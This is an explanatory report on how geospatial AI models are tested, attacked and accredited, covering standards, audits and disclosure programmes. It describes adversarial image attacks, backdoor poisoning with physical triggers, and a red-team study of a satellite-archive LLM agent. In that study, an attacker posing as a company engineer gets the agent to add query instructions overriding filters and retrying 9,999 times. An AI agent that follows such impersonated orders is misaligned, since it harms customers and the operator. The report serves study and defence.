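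In *GeoThreat*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) did much better without access to the target model. They attacked vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, and tried to make each model describe a scene of their choosing, such as a car park instead of a residential area. They altered the images to mislead five published encoders at once, so that the changes would exploit weaknesses the encoders shared.

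In two sets of tests, the attack succeeded 50 and 71 per cent of the time on GPT-5-mini, a small, older OpenAI model. It succeeded 71 to 75 per cent of the time on two models built for satellite and aerial images, so specialist training did not protect them. An attempt counted as successful if an AI judge rated the model's description as similar enough to its description of the chosen scene.

Fu and colleagues' result differs from the 4.4 per cent partly because they designed their attack to carry over between models, allowed pixel changes eight times as large, and measured something different. Neither study establishes how well an attack would survive the compression, resizing and calibration that images often go through before they reach a model.

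Radar models may be easier to attack than optical ones in one respect. Xu and colleagues describe experiments in which radar images altered to fool one model also fooled others more often than altered optical images did. To exploit this against the flood map, an attacker would have to change the image files between the satellite and the algorithms, which would be an ordinary security breach. A service that accepts images from strangers is more exposed because an attacker could submit altered images directly.

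The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers include attacked images in the training data. According to Xu and colleagues, it makes models considerably more resistant but reduces their accuracy on normal images. An operator who expects attacks to be rare may reasonably decide that the added resistance isn't worth the lost accuracy.

### Patterns on the ground and poisoned training data

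An attacker who can't reach the image files could change the scene instead, for example by painting a pattern on a roof so that a detector misses the building. This is harder because the pattern has to work from different angles and in different light, and it may fade or gather snow. At Landsat's resolution, each pixel is 30 metres across, so a pattern on one roof would blur into a single value. Images from low-flying drones show far more detail, and researchers have tested patterned patches against detectors that use these images.

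Some of this research takes place entirely on a computer. *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025) describes a team that inserted simulated patterns into existing images, using the images' metadata to make them fit the scene. Such a simulation can show that a pattern might work, but not that it would survive outdoor conditions such as winter weather.

Poisoning happens during training. The attacker adds images that contain a particular mark, or trigger, and gives them a false label, so the model learns to associate the trigger with that label. Security researchers call this a backdoor because the model behaves normally on ordinary images and fails only when the trigger appears. If the trigger is a certain arrangement of coloured tarpaulins and the false label is "empty ground", anyone who knows the arrangement can use it to hide a building from the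 model.

An ordinary accuracy test is unlikely to find a backdoor, because randomly chosen test images will rarely include the trigger. Checking where the training data came from is more promising, but a team that adapts someone else's foundation model may not be able to see that data.

### Laboratory attacks and recorded incidents

All the attacks described so far were experiments in which the researchers chose the images and usually had access to the model or a close substitute. None of these studies reports an attack on an earth observation model in real use.

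The nearest thing to an incident is electromagnetic interference with a sensor. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026), a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article about threats to AI that analyses satellite images, cites 2023 news reports of such interference over Crimea. Interference can spoil an image for a human analyst as much as for a model, so it isn't an attack on AI, even if it leads an AI system to make mistakes.

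The lack of recorded attacks is weak evidence that none have happened. Armed forces have the strongest motives to hide things from satellites, and neither the attacker nor the victim would be likely to announce an attack. A successful alteration would also look like an ordinary error. Still, an operator with a limited budget should probably deal with distribution shift and misuse first, since these occur without anyone planning them.

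### Red-teaming the HYPERVIEW soil model

Farmers can save fertiliser if they know how much phosphorus is already in a field, but laboratory soil tests are slow. In 2022 the HYPERVIEW challenge invited teams to estimate four soil properties from hyperspectral images taken from an aircraft. About 50 teams actively took part. The winning model, EAGLEEYES, inspired the model on board Intuition-1, a small Polish satellite.

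*Red Teaming Models for Hyperspectral Image Analysis Using Explainable AI* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) examined the winner, EAGLEEYES, for flaws. The European Space Agency funded the work, and three of the seven authors had posts at KP Labs, the company behind the satellite. EAGLEEYES uses four random forests, one for each soil property. Their input is a set of 1,200 features that software computes from the image, such as how steeply the reflected light changes from one wavelength to the next.

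The team began by comparing predictions with laboratory results. About 90 per cent of the predictions fell within a narrow range, whatever the soil was really like, so the model was badly wrong about unusual fields. An average score barely shows this. Suppose 95 fields have phosphorus levels close to 70, five have a level of 120, and a model always predicts 70. If its error on the ordinary fields averages 5, its overall average error is (95 × 5 + 5 × 50) / 100 = 7.25, which looks respectable, but the owners of the five rich fields would be led to buy fertiliser they don't need.

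To find out why the range was so narrow, the team used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features that produced it. The method comes from game theory, where it is used to share winnings fairly among players who contributed different amounts. If features are revealed to the model one at a time, each one changes the prediction by an amount that depends on which features were revealed before it. The method therefore averages each feature's effect over every possible order.

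A model with two features, A and B, might predict 50 on average, 60 given only A, 54 given only B, and 70 given both. A adds 10 if it comes first and 16 if it comes after B (70 − 54), so its Shapley value is the average, 13. B adds 4 if it comes first and 10 if it comes after A, so its value is 7. The two values add up to 20, the difference between this prediction of 70 and the average of 50.

In general, if there are *p* features and *v*(*S*) is the prediction when the model knows only the set *S*, the Shapley value of feature *i* is the sum, over every set *S* that excludes *i*, of

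|*S*|! (*p* − |*S*| − 1)! / *p*! × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)].

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. Nobody could list all the orders of 1,200 features, but efficient shortcuts exist for models made of decision trees. The average size of a feature's values over many images shows how much the model relies on it.

EAGLEEYES relied mostly on fewer than 1 per cent of its features. Even the most influential feature for phosphorus stopped affecting the model's output once it passed a certain value, which helps explain the narrow range. A less influential feature seemed to matter mainly because the model had memorised a few unusual fields. The team then retrained the model with only three features.

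| Soil property | Average error with 1,200 features | Average error with 3 features |
|---|---|---|
| Phosphorus | 22.6 | 23.3 |
| Potassium | 48.4 | 48.7 |
| Magnesium | 31.3 | 32.6 |
| Acidity (pH) | 0.206 | 0.213 |

The error rose by at most about 4 per cent, and by at most 5 per cent in other versions of the model, including one adapted to the satellite's camera. This is useful for a satellite with little computing power, but it also means that the other 1,197 features had contributed almost nothing. The smaller model is about as inaccurate as the original, so it doesn't fix the problem.

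### Red-teaming or model analysis?

Zaigrajew and colleagues call their work red-teaming, though under the usual definition of that term it was model analysis. They studied how the model behaved on the challenge's existing data, but didn't search for inputs that would make it fail or describe anyone who might cause or suffer a failure. The work did have some features of red-teaming, since they set out to find faults, had full access to the model and confirmed their main suspicion with an experiment.

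All the images came from a single day, 3 March 2021, so a buyer can't infer from the study how the model would perform in another season or country, or on soil wet from recent rain. A red team would probably have started by collecting images of wet soil or fields with crop residue and looking for the worst predictions. It might have found more dramatic failures but missed that the model barely used its inputs. An operator would benefit from both red-teaming and model analysis, and model analysis is cheaper because it needs no new fieldwork.

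### Agents that query satellite archives

Red-teaming in the usual sense, with deliberate attacks, has begun with language-model agents. Satellite archives are hard to search without training, so some companies are developing agents that turn plain-English requests into queries. Gao, Cumming and colleagues tested one made for SkyWatch, a Canadian company that sells access to satellite images, in *Risk-Aware LLM Agents for Geospatial Data Retrieval*. They presented the work in July 2026 at the congress of ISPRS, the international society for photogrammetry and remote sensing. One of the researchers works for SkyWatch.

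The system has two agents, one for general conversation and one for writing the queries. The team used PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming program, to run another language model as the attacker. The attacker played various characters and had five turns in each conversation to achieve one of three aims: corrupt a query, make the agent speak inappropriately, or draw it off topic. An AI judge scored each attempt from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.8 or more counted as a success.

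Most attempts failed. For corrupted queries, the average score was 0.09, and at least half the attempts scored zero. But a few succeeded completely. The attacker posed as an engineer from SkyWatch or one of its customers and got the agent to add instructions that would override all filters, suppress warnings and retry a request up to 9,999 times. If the archive applied them, a customer could end up with unsuitable images or a very large number of requests. Knowing the format of the agent's queries helped the attacker.

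The team also tried a separate filter that checks every message before the agents see it. It blocked every attack, but the team found it too rigid for normal conversation and ran the remaining tests without it. Without the filter, SkyWatch was more pleasant to use but occasionally accepted false orders. The team plans a more flexible filter.

The results don't clearly show which underlying language model was safest. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest average score, 0.12 (lower is safer), but failed completely at least once. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite averaged 0.14 and never scored above 0.8, so the team considered it the most robust. A company worried about rare but severe failures would probably agree. However, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also scored the answers, and a model may give better scores to answers that resemble its own.

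The team also usually ran each combination of settings, character and aim only five times, and five failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 45 per cent. To save money, it used a weaker model as the attacker in most tests. A stronger model was better at corrupting queries in a direct comparison, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often than these results suggest.

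## Which standards and accreditation schemes cover geospatial AI?

Researchers who test AI models for satellite imagery mostly choose their own images, scores and definitions of success, so one team's results are hard to compare with another's. Mapmakers dealt with a similar problem decades ago by agreeing on how to describe errors in geographic data. Their standards also apply to maps made by AI, but they describe a finished map, while someone who relies on a model needs to know how good its next map will be.

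### Who writes geospatial standards

ISO/TC 211, ISO's committee on geographic information, has worked since 1994 on subjects such as coordinates and metadata (the information that describes a dataset). The Open Geospatial Consortium (OGC), founded the same year, has companies, government agencies and universities as members. Its standards mostly help one organisation's software read another's data. The two bodies often publish matching versions of the same standard. OGC's documents are free, while ISO sells most of its own.

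The Committee on Earth Observation Satellites (CEOS), founded in 1984, is made up of space agencies and other public bodies that run satellites or use their data. CEOS can't compel its members to do anything, but if they agree to process their images to the same specification, everyone who downloads those images benefits.

### Rules for the data

ISO 19157 is the main standard on the quality of geographic data. It divides errors into types that apply to a flood map made by AI just as they do to one drawn by hand.

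| Aspect of quality | Example of an error on a flood map |
|---|---|
| Completeness | A flooded area is missing, or the map shows one that doesn't exist |
| Thematic accuracy | The map labels a permanent lake as a flood |
| Positional accuracy | The edge of the flood is 40 metres too far north |
| Temporal quality | The map gives the wrong time for the satellite pass |
| Logical consistency | The same pixel is both flooded and excluded from the analysis |

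The standard also covers how to measure each aspect and report the result. It sets no minimum quality because the quality needed depends on the use. A 40-metre error may put a road on the wrong side of the water, but it hardly changes an estimate of a country's total flooded area.

CEOS sets minimum requirements for images rather than maps. Its specifications for "analysis-ready data" require producers to process images, for example by correcting their geometry and marking unusable pixels, so that users can analyse them with little further work. Each specification also has stricter goals. Producers assess their own products, and CEOS specialists review the assessments. The processing helps AI developers by removing some differences between images that are unrelated to the ground, but it can't remove distribution shift caused by real differences on the ground, such as a new region or season.

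CEOS also supports QA4EO, a quality assurance framework for earth observation. Its central principle is that every data product should come with a quality indicator based on a documented comparison with agreed reference standards. In practice, producers try to track uncertainty through each processing step. Suppose a simple flood algorithm counts any pixel below −17 decibels as water, and the radar noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 decibels. A dry pixel whose true value is −16.5 decibels is one standard deviation above the limit, so the algorithm will mislabel it as water about 16% of the time.

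A neural network has no single limit of this kind. Its producer can run it many times on slightly altered images and count how often the answer changes. But this measures only the effect of noise, and the network may give the same wrong answer every time for a landscape missing from its training data.

These rules all work best when the producer has time to check a product before releasing it. The maker of a land-cover map published every few years can send people to check a random sample of places. The Copernicus flood service publishes within hours, so a field check of each map would finish too late to help. A planner has to rely on checks of maps from earlier floods, which are good evidence only if the next flood resembles those floods.

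### A standard for training data

A model's training data is one clue to whether it will cope with the next flood. OGC's *Training Data Markup Language for Artificial Intelligence (TrainingDML-AI) Part 1* (2026) defines a common way to describe the examples used to train a model. OGC completed the first version in August 2023. ISO published *Geographic information — Training data markup language for artificial intelligence* (2025), numbered ISO 19178-1, on 27 May 2025, and it covers the same material. OGC published an update, version 1.0.1, on 20 August 2026, partly in response to comments on an ISO draft. A month later, ISO registered the final draft of its revision for formal approval.

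A record has four parts. The basic part, which every conforming system must support, covers the dataset, its samples, the task and the labels. A label can apply to a whole scene, an object such as a ship, or each pixel. The other three parts are optional and cover provenance (who labelled the samples and how), quality, and changes between versions.

Suppose a developer trains a neural network to replace one of the flood service's three algorithms. A shortened record of the network's training data, with invented entries, might look like this.

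| Field | Entry | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and name | EU-FLOOD-3, "European river floods" | Yes |
| Description | 12,000 radar image tiles from 60 floods | Yes |
| Licence | Free for any use with attribution | Yes |
| Task | Give every pixel a class | Yes |
| Spatial extent | 36° to 60° north, 10° west to 30° east | No |
| Classes | Dry land 90% of pixels, flood 6%, permanent water 4% | No |
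| Lineage | Sentinel-1 images from 2018 to 2025, corrected for terrain | No |
| Labellers and method | Four analysts outlined water by hand on aerial photographs | No |
| Label accuracy | A fifth analyst relabelled 1,000 random pixels and disagreed on 40 | No |
| Missing labels | 12 of 200 known flooded fields have no flood label | No |
| Class balance | 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1 | No |
| Changes since version 2 | 800 new tiles, 40 corrections, 15 deletions | No |

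A buyer who reads this record should ignore any claim based on overall accuracy, because only 6 per cent of the pixels are flooded and a network that never reported a flood would be right about the other 94 per cent. The fifth analyst disagreed with only 4 per cent of the labels, but if most of those lie along the edges of floods, a large share of the flood labels could be wrong.

Class balance figures from two developers may not be comparable, because OGC requires the record to identify the measure but lets the developer choose it. The developer here used −Σ *p* ln *p* / ln 3, where *p* is each class's share of the pixels, so three equal classes would score 1. Dividing the smallest share by the largest would have given 0.04 for the same data.

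A balanced dataset isn't necessarily representative either. One with equal numbers of flooded, dry and permanently wet pixels would score 1 for class balance, although few real landscapes have that mix. OGC lists unrepresentative data among the problems a record should describe, but class balance is the only new quality measure it defines for training data. The spatial extent would show a planner in Bangladesh that this network was trained on European floods, but it wouldn't show a planner in Portugal whether any of the 60 floods had been there.

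The developer could add the optional location and date of each sample. A user could then measure the distance from a new flood to the nearest training sample, which the methods for estimating a map's accuracy require. Dates would also have helped buyers of the HYPERVIEW soil model, whose training images all came from one day in March.

### What a complete record leaves out

TrainingDML-AI sets no minimum for data quality or model performance, so a developer can complete every field without showing that the network works. The record would still conform if the fifth analyst had disagreed on 400 of the 1,000 pixels.

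Most of the useful entries are also optional. The standard defines 23 attributes for an earth observation dataset as a whole, and only four are compulsory: the identifier, name, description and licence. The conformance tests apply to the formats used to write these records, not to the datasets. An inspector reads a format's specification and confirms that it has the right fields with the right names and types. A format can leave out elements it can't support, though OGC recommends that its designers explain why. A supplier's statement that its data "conform to TrainingDML-AI" therefore doesn't establish that anyone measured the label errors.

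The standard also doesn't protect data from tampering. OGC states that it made no security considerations for the standard. It acknowledges that anyone may be able to download, change and pass on a dataset, and suggests publishing a hash, a short code calculated from a file that should change if the file does. Its example is MD5, an old method for which attackers can create two different files with the same hash. The creator of a poisoned dataset could in principle offer a clean copy for inspection and distribute the poisoned one under the same hash. A modern method such as SHA-256 would prevent this.

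Foundation models usually learn first from huge collections of unlabelled images, but ISO's scope refers to supervised learning, which uses labels. If the developer had adapted a foundation model to floods, a perfect record of the 12,000 flood tiles might cover only a tiny part of the data used to build the product.

### The US accreditation pilot

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images for the US armed forces and for disaster response, has a scheme called Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models, or AGAIM. The agency's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, announced the pilot on 30 August 2024, according to DefenseScoop (2024). It was to set a new government standard for assessing how robust and reliable computer vision models are.

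A few days later, NGA (2024) described the assessment more narrowly, saying that accreditation evaluates "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures". By that description, NGA examines how a team built and tested its model, but may not test the model itself.

Reviewing test procedures is useful for satellite models because a bad procedure can badly mislead users. For example, an evaluator who read the test plan for the central African biomass model could have objected to its random split without running the model. But a model with an excellent test plan may still be poor, and NGA didn't mention a minimum score in its announcement.

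NGA uses the models it accredits, so its accreditation is second-party assessment in ISO/IEC's terms. As a customer, NGA has a good reason to look for faults, because they will affect its own analysts. But it also wants to adopt AI quickly, and lists faster adoption among the benefits of accreditation. These aims could conflict if a model it urgently needs performs badly. Alongside the pilot, NGA launched a course for people who build or use geospatial AI. At the end of the course, they sign a pledge to do so responsibly.

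NGA included the scheme among the initiatives its new chief AI officer, Mark Munsell, would use to govern AI. In 2025 ExecutiveGov reported that the agency had created a post of director for AI standards. SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) reports that by May 2026 NGA was running an "A-GAME Computer Vision Model Accreditation Campaign", due to end on 21 July. NGA pronounces AGAIM as "A-GAME", so the campaign is almost certainly a continuation of the pilot.

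SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reports that companies in the campaign go through a 90-day process. Accredited models count as vetted for operational use, which could give their companies an advantage in competing for government contracts. NGA's deputy director, Brett Markham, said the agency lacked the time and expertise to build the most advanced models itself, so it has to judge models built by others. SpaceNews describes the process as validating algorithms, which suggests that NGA may now test the models as well as the procedures behind them.

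The difference affects how long an accreditation remains useful. A supplier that retrains its model every month would produce three new versions during a 90-day process, so accreditation of one version could be out of date when it arrives. Accreditation of the supplier's procedures would last longer but, like an ISO 27001 certificate, show less about any one version. NGA's announcement and the press reports of the campaign don't make clear which kind a supplier receives. They also don't give the criteria or name any accredited models, so a civilian agency couldn't use the scheme to choose a flood model.

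### An audit of 152 papers

Buyers without access to NGA's findings may turn to published research. In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) audited 152 papers from 2019 to 2025 on geospatial foundation models and their immediate predecessors, and concluded that the literature can't show which model is best.

The team started with papers from earlier surveys, then added others by following citations, searching for keywords and asking experts. Two AI models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5 Codex, extracted details such as training data and test results. One researcher checked every case where two AI passes disagreed. Five people separately checked 37 of the papers and agreed with 89 per cent of the extracted entries.

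| What the team looked for | Finding |
|---|---|
| Release of the model's parameters, or weights | 59 of 152 papers release none |
| Use of the ten most common benchmarks | 50 of 143 papers use none of them |
| Use of the same training data as another paper | 94 of 126 papers have a combination of their own |
| Agreement on a model's score in the same test | In 47 of 252 cases, scores differ by 5 points or more |

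The totals vary because some papers lack the necessary details. Of the 59 papers without weights, 29 provide code, but a user would have to retrain the model, which may be too expensive. The papers use 401 benchmarks in total. The number of benchmarks that appear in only one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025, so the field is not settling on a common set.

### Why the same model gets different scores

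The audit's most striking result is that the same model can have very different scores on the same test in different papers. CROMA, which combines radar and optical images, scores 30.1 in one paper and 62.2 in another on a test of mapping cashew plantations. The measure is intersection over union, averaged across classes. For each class, it is the area that both the map and the reference data assign to the class, as a percentage of the area that at least one of them assigns to it. If the mapped and true plantations cover equal areas, a score of 30.1 for that class means that 46 per cent of the mapped area is right, and a score of 62.2 means that 77 per cent is. A government planning farm subsidies might reject the first map and accept the second.

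The explanation may be the decoder, the part added to a foundation model to turn its description of an image into a map. A powerful decoder can raise the score even when the foundation model is the same, and Corley and colleagues couldn't tell from the papers whether the decoders matched. In another case, a paper seems to have misnamed a model, since its scores for ResNet-50 match those from an earlier experiment with the smaller ResNet-18. TrainingDML-AI wouldn't prevent such confusion, because its optional field for published scores holds only the paper's identifier, the algorithm and the results, not the test procedure.

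The ten largest of the 47 disagreements each involve a score from one of four papers, so a few unusual papers may account for many of the disagreements. The human checkers had the most trouble with the sampled test results, and mainly disagreed about how to classify the test procedure. If the AI tools grouped different tests together, the audit itself would have created some of the disagreements.

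The median gap between papers' scores was only 0.1 points, but some of this agreement may come from researchers copying a rival's score from an earlier paper instead of running the test again. The 252 cases therefore can't show how often independent tests would produce the same score, but they do support the audit's main point that readers can't rank models by comparing tables from different papers.

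### Six proposed rules for research papers

Corley and colleagues propose six rules, and ask conferences to treat a serious departure from them as grounds for concern when reviewing a paper.

| Proposed rule | What readers could then find out |
|---|---|
| Release the weights under a named licence, or explain why not | Whether they get the same results |
| Use a shared core of benchmarks suited to the model | How it compares with its rivals |
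| Mark each rival's score as copied or rerun | Whether the comparison used the same conditions |
| Report the variation between runs where affordable | Whether a lead could be due to chance |
| Build one shared evaluation tool for the field | Whether every team followed the same procedure |
| Separate the effects of new data, architecture and training method | What caused an improvement |

The fourth rule would affect many claims of a narrow lead. Scores typically vary by about one point between runs, according to the audit. If that is the standard deviation, two equally good models, each run once, will differ by more than 2.8 points (1.96 × √2) about one time in 20. Averaging three runs of each model lowers that threshold to 1.6 points.

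The shared tool is the hardest to deliver, because no single research team can impose it. Language model developers already have such tools, with numbered versions of each test, so anyone can reproduce a score from the names of the model and the task. Geospatial researchers have collections such as GEO-Bench, which supplies images already divided for training and testing. The cashew test comes from GEO-Bench, yet its scores still disagreed, so sharing the data wasn't enough. The researchers who did the audit suggest GEO-Bench as a possible starting point for the tool. Several of them helped create it, and one developed CROMA. They acknowledge that their work has contributed to the problems they describe.

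### Objections to the proposals

Corley and colleagues answer several objections in advance. One is that a young field will sort itself out. They reply that benchmark use has not become more concentrated since 2023, and the growing number of one-off benchmarks supports this. Another is that the audit judges the field by its weakest papers. Counting only the 87 papers from major journals and conferences lowers the share without weights from 39 to 30 per cent, but hardly changes the share of score comparisons with a gap of at least 5 points (20 per cent instead of 19).

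The diversity of satellite data is a stronger objection. The same test can't be used for a radar model and an optical model, and a benchmark for counting ships is irrelevant to a forester. The proposal allows for this with separate groups of tests for different sensors and tasks. That diversity also doesn't explain the cashew result, since both papers used the same model and the same images.

Corley and colleagues concede more to the objection that a fixed set of tests encourages developers to tune their models to it. They recommend updating the set and adding tests from new places and dates. They also accept that a reproducible result may be irrelevant to a particular user. A model may do well on small image patches but produce a poor map, and its score can be too high if the training and test samples come from places close together. Even if every researcher followed the six rules, a flood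 service would have to test the top-scoring model on floods in its own region. The rules also don't require adversarial tests, so the top-scoring model could be easy to fool.

Some developers can't release their weights because of commercial contracts, security rules or the licence for the satellite images. Corley and colleagues accept these reasons as long as the paper names them. Of the 59 papers without weights, 26 state that they don't release any. Corley and colleagues couldn't find weights for the other 33.

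## What happens when an outsider finds a flaw in a geospatial AI product?

Researchers who find fault with a published paper can publish their own, but someone who finds a flaw in a working product has to get the operator's attention. How easy that is depends mostly on whether the flaw is a security vulnerability.

Suppose one researcher finds that changing a number in a satellite data portal's web address shows her another user's saved searches, including the places that user is watching. Suppose another finds that a flood map shows dry land where there is standing water under vegetation.

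### A security hole in a data portal

If the portal belongs to NASA, the first researcher would follow NASA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, last revised in August 2025. Once she has confirmed the vulnerability, she must stop testing and send the steps to reproduce it through the bounty platform Bugcrowd. NASA promises to acknowledge the report within three business days and asks her to keep it private for 90 days. It treats good-faith testing under its rules as authorised and won't take legal action over it. If someone else sues her, NASA will make it known that her testing was authorised.

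An outsider who reports a flaw to NASA won't be paid, but NASA may send her a letter of recognition if it accepts and fixes the problem. Duplicates and reports in the lowest priority class don't qualify. Rikodesmon, in *Publicly Accessible NASA Internal Shipping Document Exposing Sensitive Information*, mentions having had some reports turned down for each reason.

NASA's policy excludes its contractors' systems, which can hold the data. In 2017 a researcher at the security company UpGuard found sensitive data related to the US geospatial intelligence agency, NGA, in an Amazon storage area that needed no password. MeriTalk reported that it might belong to the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. Under NASA's rules, someone who found NASA data in a similar place should tell NASA, but would not be allowed to test the storage service.

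The US Defense Department, NGA's parent, has accepted vulnerability reports since 2016. In January 2021 it extended the programme from public-facing websites to all publicly accessible systems, according to *Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, published by its cyber crime centre, DC3. A separate programme covers defence contractors. Staff check a tester's proof, and a military headquarters then orders the system's owner to fix the problem, according to The Record. Classified systems remain off limits. According to HackerOne, the programme offered no rewards at its launch, but the department later ran a short paid contest, Hack U.S., partly to learn whether money would bring in more important reports.

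The European Space Agency (ESA) allows testing on 12 listed assets, 11 of them web addresses. By 20 October 2026 it had received 140 reports and accepted 10. Some of the rest were probably still under review, since ESA takes more than three weeks on average to decide. Testers may not discuss a vulnerability without ESA's written consent, and the programme page lists no deadline for giving it. Testers therefore lack the usual publication deadline, which leaves them with less influence over how quickly ESA acts.

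Copernicus is harder to deal with because several organisations run its services. The European Commission's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* covers the Commission's own information systems. But the 2024 annual report of the Copernicus Data Space Ecosystem, the programme's main data portal, names two commercial clouds. A consortium produces the flood maps. A tester should ask which sites the Commission's permission covers before testing any of them.

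Some national bodies take reports through an intermediary. On its *Responsible Disclosure* page, the Dutch land registry (Kadaster) asks people to report vulnerabilities to the national cyber security centre.

Esri (2026), which makes the mapping software ArcGIS, has unusually detailed rules for a company. It protects testers from legal action but forbids them to analyse its program code, which it regards as reverse engineering. Testers need a prior agreement to test services that Esri hosts. Esri also rejects unchecked reports from automated scanners, because typically more than 80 per cent of their findings are false.

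Planet, whose satellites photograph the Earth daily, has run a private bounty on the HackerOne platform. FireBounty's *Planet Labs* (2022), a copy of the rules, mentions higher rewards for exceptional reports about customers' information. A list of the places a customer monitors could reveal what a mining company plans or what a government suspects, so reporting the flaw in the portal might have earned a higher reward. Planet's *Security* page now invites reports from anyone but doesn't mention payment or legal protection, and it is unclear whether the bounty still runs. Airbus, which also sells satellite images, credits people who report vulnerabilities but has no bounty.

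| Organisation | What outsiders may test | Promise not to sue | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | Listed domains, including nasa.gov | Yes | None |
| European Space Agency | 12 listed assets | Not on the programme page | None |
| US Defense Department | All publicly accessible systems | Yes | None, except in separate contests |
| Esri | Its software, and hosted services by agreement | Yes | None |
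| Planet (2022 terms) | Two domains and their subdomains | Yes | Yes, amounts not stated |

Some space companies pay outsiders who report flaws. ITPro's *SpaceX bug bounty offers up to $25,000 per Starlink exploit* describes rewards that start at $100 and averaged $972 for the first 41 reports, though Starlink provides internet access rather than images of the Earth.

### Hacking a satellite in orbit

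Disclosure programmes mostly cover websites and software on the ground. The US Air Force and Space Force held four contests, called Hack-A-Sat, to let hackers practise on spacecraft too.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Hack-A-Sat* page describes how the contests became more realistic. The first used flatsats, which simulate a satellite on the ground, and included one indirect challenge in orbit. In the second, teams attacked and defended flatsats. The third used a digital twin, or simulated copy, of a small satellite called Moonlighter. The fourth, in August 2023, used Moonlighter itself in orbit.

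Five teams, chosen from more than 700, reached that final. They faced two challenges on the ground and seven in orbit, according to Breaking Defense. In one, they had to take control of Moonlighter, make it photograph a target of their choice and download the picture. In another, they had to bypass its restrictions on photographing certain places. The Italian team mHACKeroni won the top prize of $50,000.

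These two challenges are relevant to earth observation because a customer needs to know that nobody else can redirect the camera or remove its restrictions. But both tested control of the spacecraft, so a team could have won without anyone checking whether software interpreted the pictures correctly.

The format would also be hard to open to everyone. The organisers limited the final to five teams because Moonlighter made only a limited number of passes during the contest, according to Hack-A-Sat. Their website leaves open whether there will be a fifth contest.

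### A flood map that misses water under vegetation

Calm open water appears dark in radar images, but water under vegetation may not. Leaves can reflect the pulse before it reaches the water, and a pulse that bounces off the water and then off a trunk may return stronger than one from dry ground. An algorithm that looks for dark patches will miss the water in both cases.

The second researcher should first check the map's exclusion mask. If the mask covers the place, the map doesn't show whether the ground there is flooded. If the place is outside the mask and the map shows dry land, she has found an error, and possibly a flaw that affects similar places.

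A security form is the wrong place to report a flaw in a geospatial AI product unless the flaw creates a security risk. NASA asks people not to use its form for faults that don't result in a vulnerability. Esri accepts questions about security, privacy and compliance through its *Report a Security or Privacy Concern* page, and says the page is not a technical support channel.

Mapping services have forms for ordinary errors. Google separates reports of wrong or missing data in Google Maps from general feedback, and it lets users report outdated satellite images but doesn't commit to a date for replacing them. Such forms work well for a missing address, which an editor can add. An error in a flood map is different because the water will soon be gone and correcting one map won't stop the next from having the same error. The Copernicus data portal's user support may pass a complaint to the right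 team, but a support request doesn't oblige anyone to test the model or tell other users.

The researcher could send her evidence to a group that validates flood maps. If the group used it, other users would eventually see the result in a validation report. But evaluators usually choose which floods to study, and they may not choose one on her river.

She could also write a scientific comment or paper, but this can be slow. In the argument over how to test maps of forest biomass, the critique appeared in 2020 and the main reply in 2021. Data challenges are no quicker. HYPERVIEW, the 2022 soil-mapping contest, ranked teams by their predictions. A separate research project showed that the winning model barely used most of its inputs, but it was not published until 2024.

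Bounties for AI products are not much help either. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists hallucinations, meaning false statements by a model, among the content problems that Google's programme doesn't cover. A geospatial model that shows dry land where there is none makes much the same kind of error. The Pentagon's 2024 bias bounty paid for reports of bad model behaviour, but only in chatbots.

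As of 5 December 2026, no space agency, satellite company or mapping service appears to pay for reports that a model's output is wrong, and none of the disclosure programmes described above lists wrong outputs as reportable flaws. Google Maps accepts reports of individual errors, but its forms are not designed for evidence that a model keeps failing in one type of landscape.

### A bounty for the flood map

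All the rules and figures in this example are invented. Suppose the operator claims that version 3 of its map shows at least 85 per cent of floodwater outside the exclusion mask. The map could miss many flooded fields and still meet that claim, so paying for each missed field would be expensive and teach the operator little. The operator instead pays a bounty for identifying a describable condition, such as a type of vegetation, in which the map shows much less than 85 per cent of floodwater.

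Reviewers first check that the report is complete. Here are the rules, with one report that meets them and one that doesn't.

| Evidence | Rule | Report on willow plantations | Report on a forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | At least 2 hectares of missed water, outside the mask | 6 hectares, none masked | 40 hectares, all masked |
| Date | Reference data from within three hours of the satellite pass | Pass at 05:50 on 14 April, photographs at 07:30 | "Last Tuesday" |
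| Input scene | The radar image's identifier and the map version | Both given | Neither given |
| Independent reference data | Original photographs or field measurements | Drone photographs, plus a river gauge showing a 4-centimetre change since the pass | Another flood map made from the same radar image |

The forest report meets none of the criteria. The mask had already flagged that forest for users, and a second map made from the same image isn't independent evidence. The flood may have been real, but reviewers can't learn anything about the model from the report.

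The willow report then moves to a reproduction test. The operator reruns version 3 on the same image to confirm that it misses the same water. A university group then randomly selects 20 other flooded willow plantations for which aerial photographs exist, each from a different flood if possible, and checks one point in each plantation. The report passes if the map misses at least 7 of the 20.

A map that found 85 per cent of the water in willow plantations would miss 7 or more points only about 2 times in 100, while one that found 40 per cent would almost always miss that many. A milder flaw could easily escape, since a map that found 65 per cent would miss fewer than 7 points about 4 times in 10. The test also makes faked photographs less profitable, because a reporter earns nothing unless the map fails at places chosen by someone else. If 50 reports of imaginary flaws reached this stage,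 about one would still pass by chance.

Reviewers then add up points for severity.

| | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test points missed | 35–49% | 50–74% | 75% or more |
| People living within a kilometre of the reported water | Fewer than 100 | 100–999 | 1,000 or more |
| Map's stated uncertainty where it missed the reported water | Above 30% | 10–30% | Below 10% |

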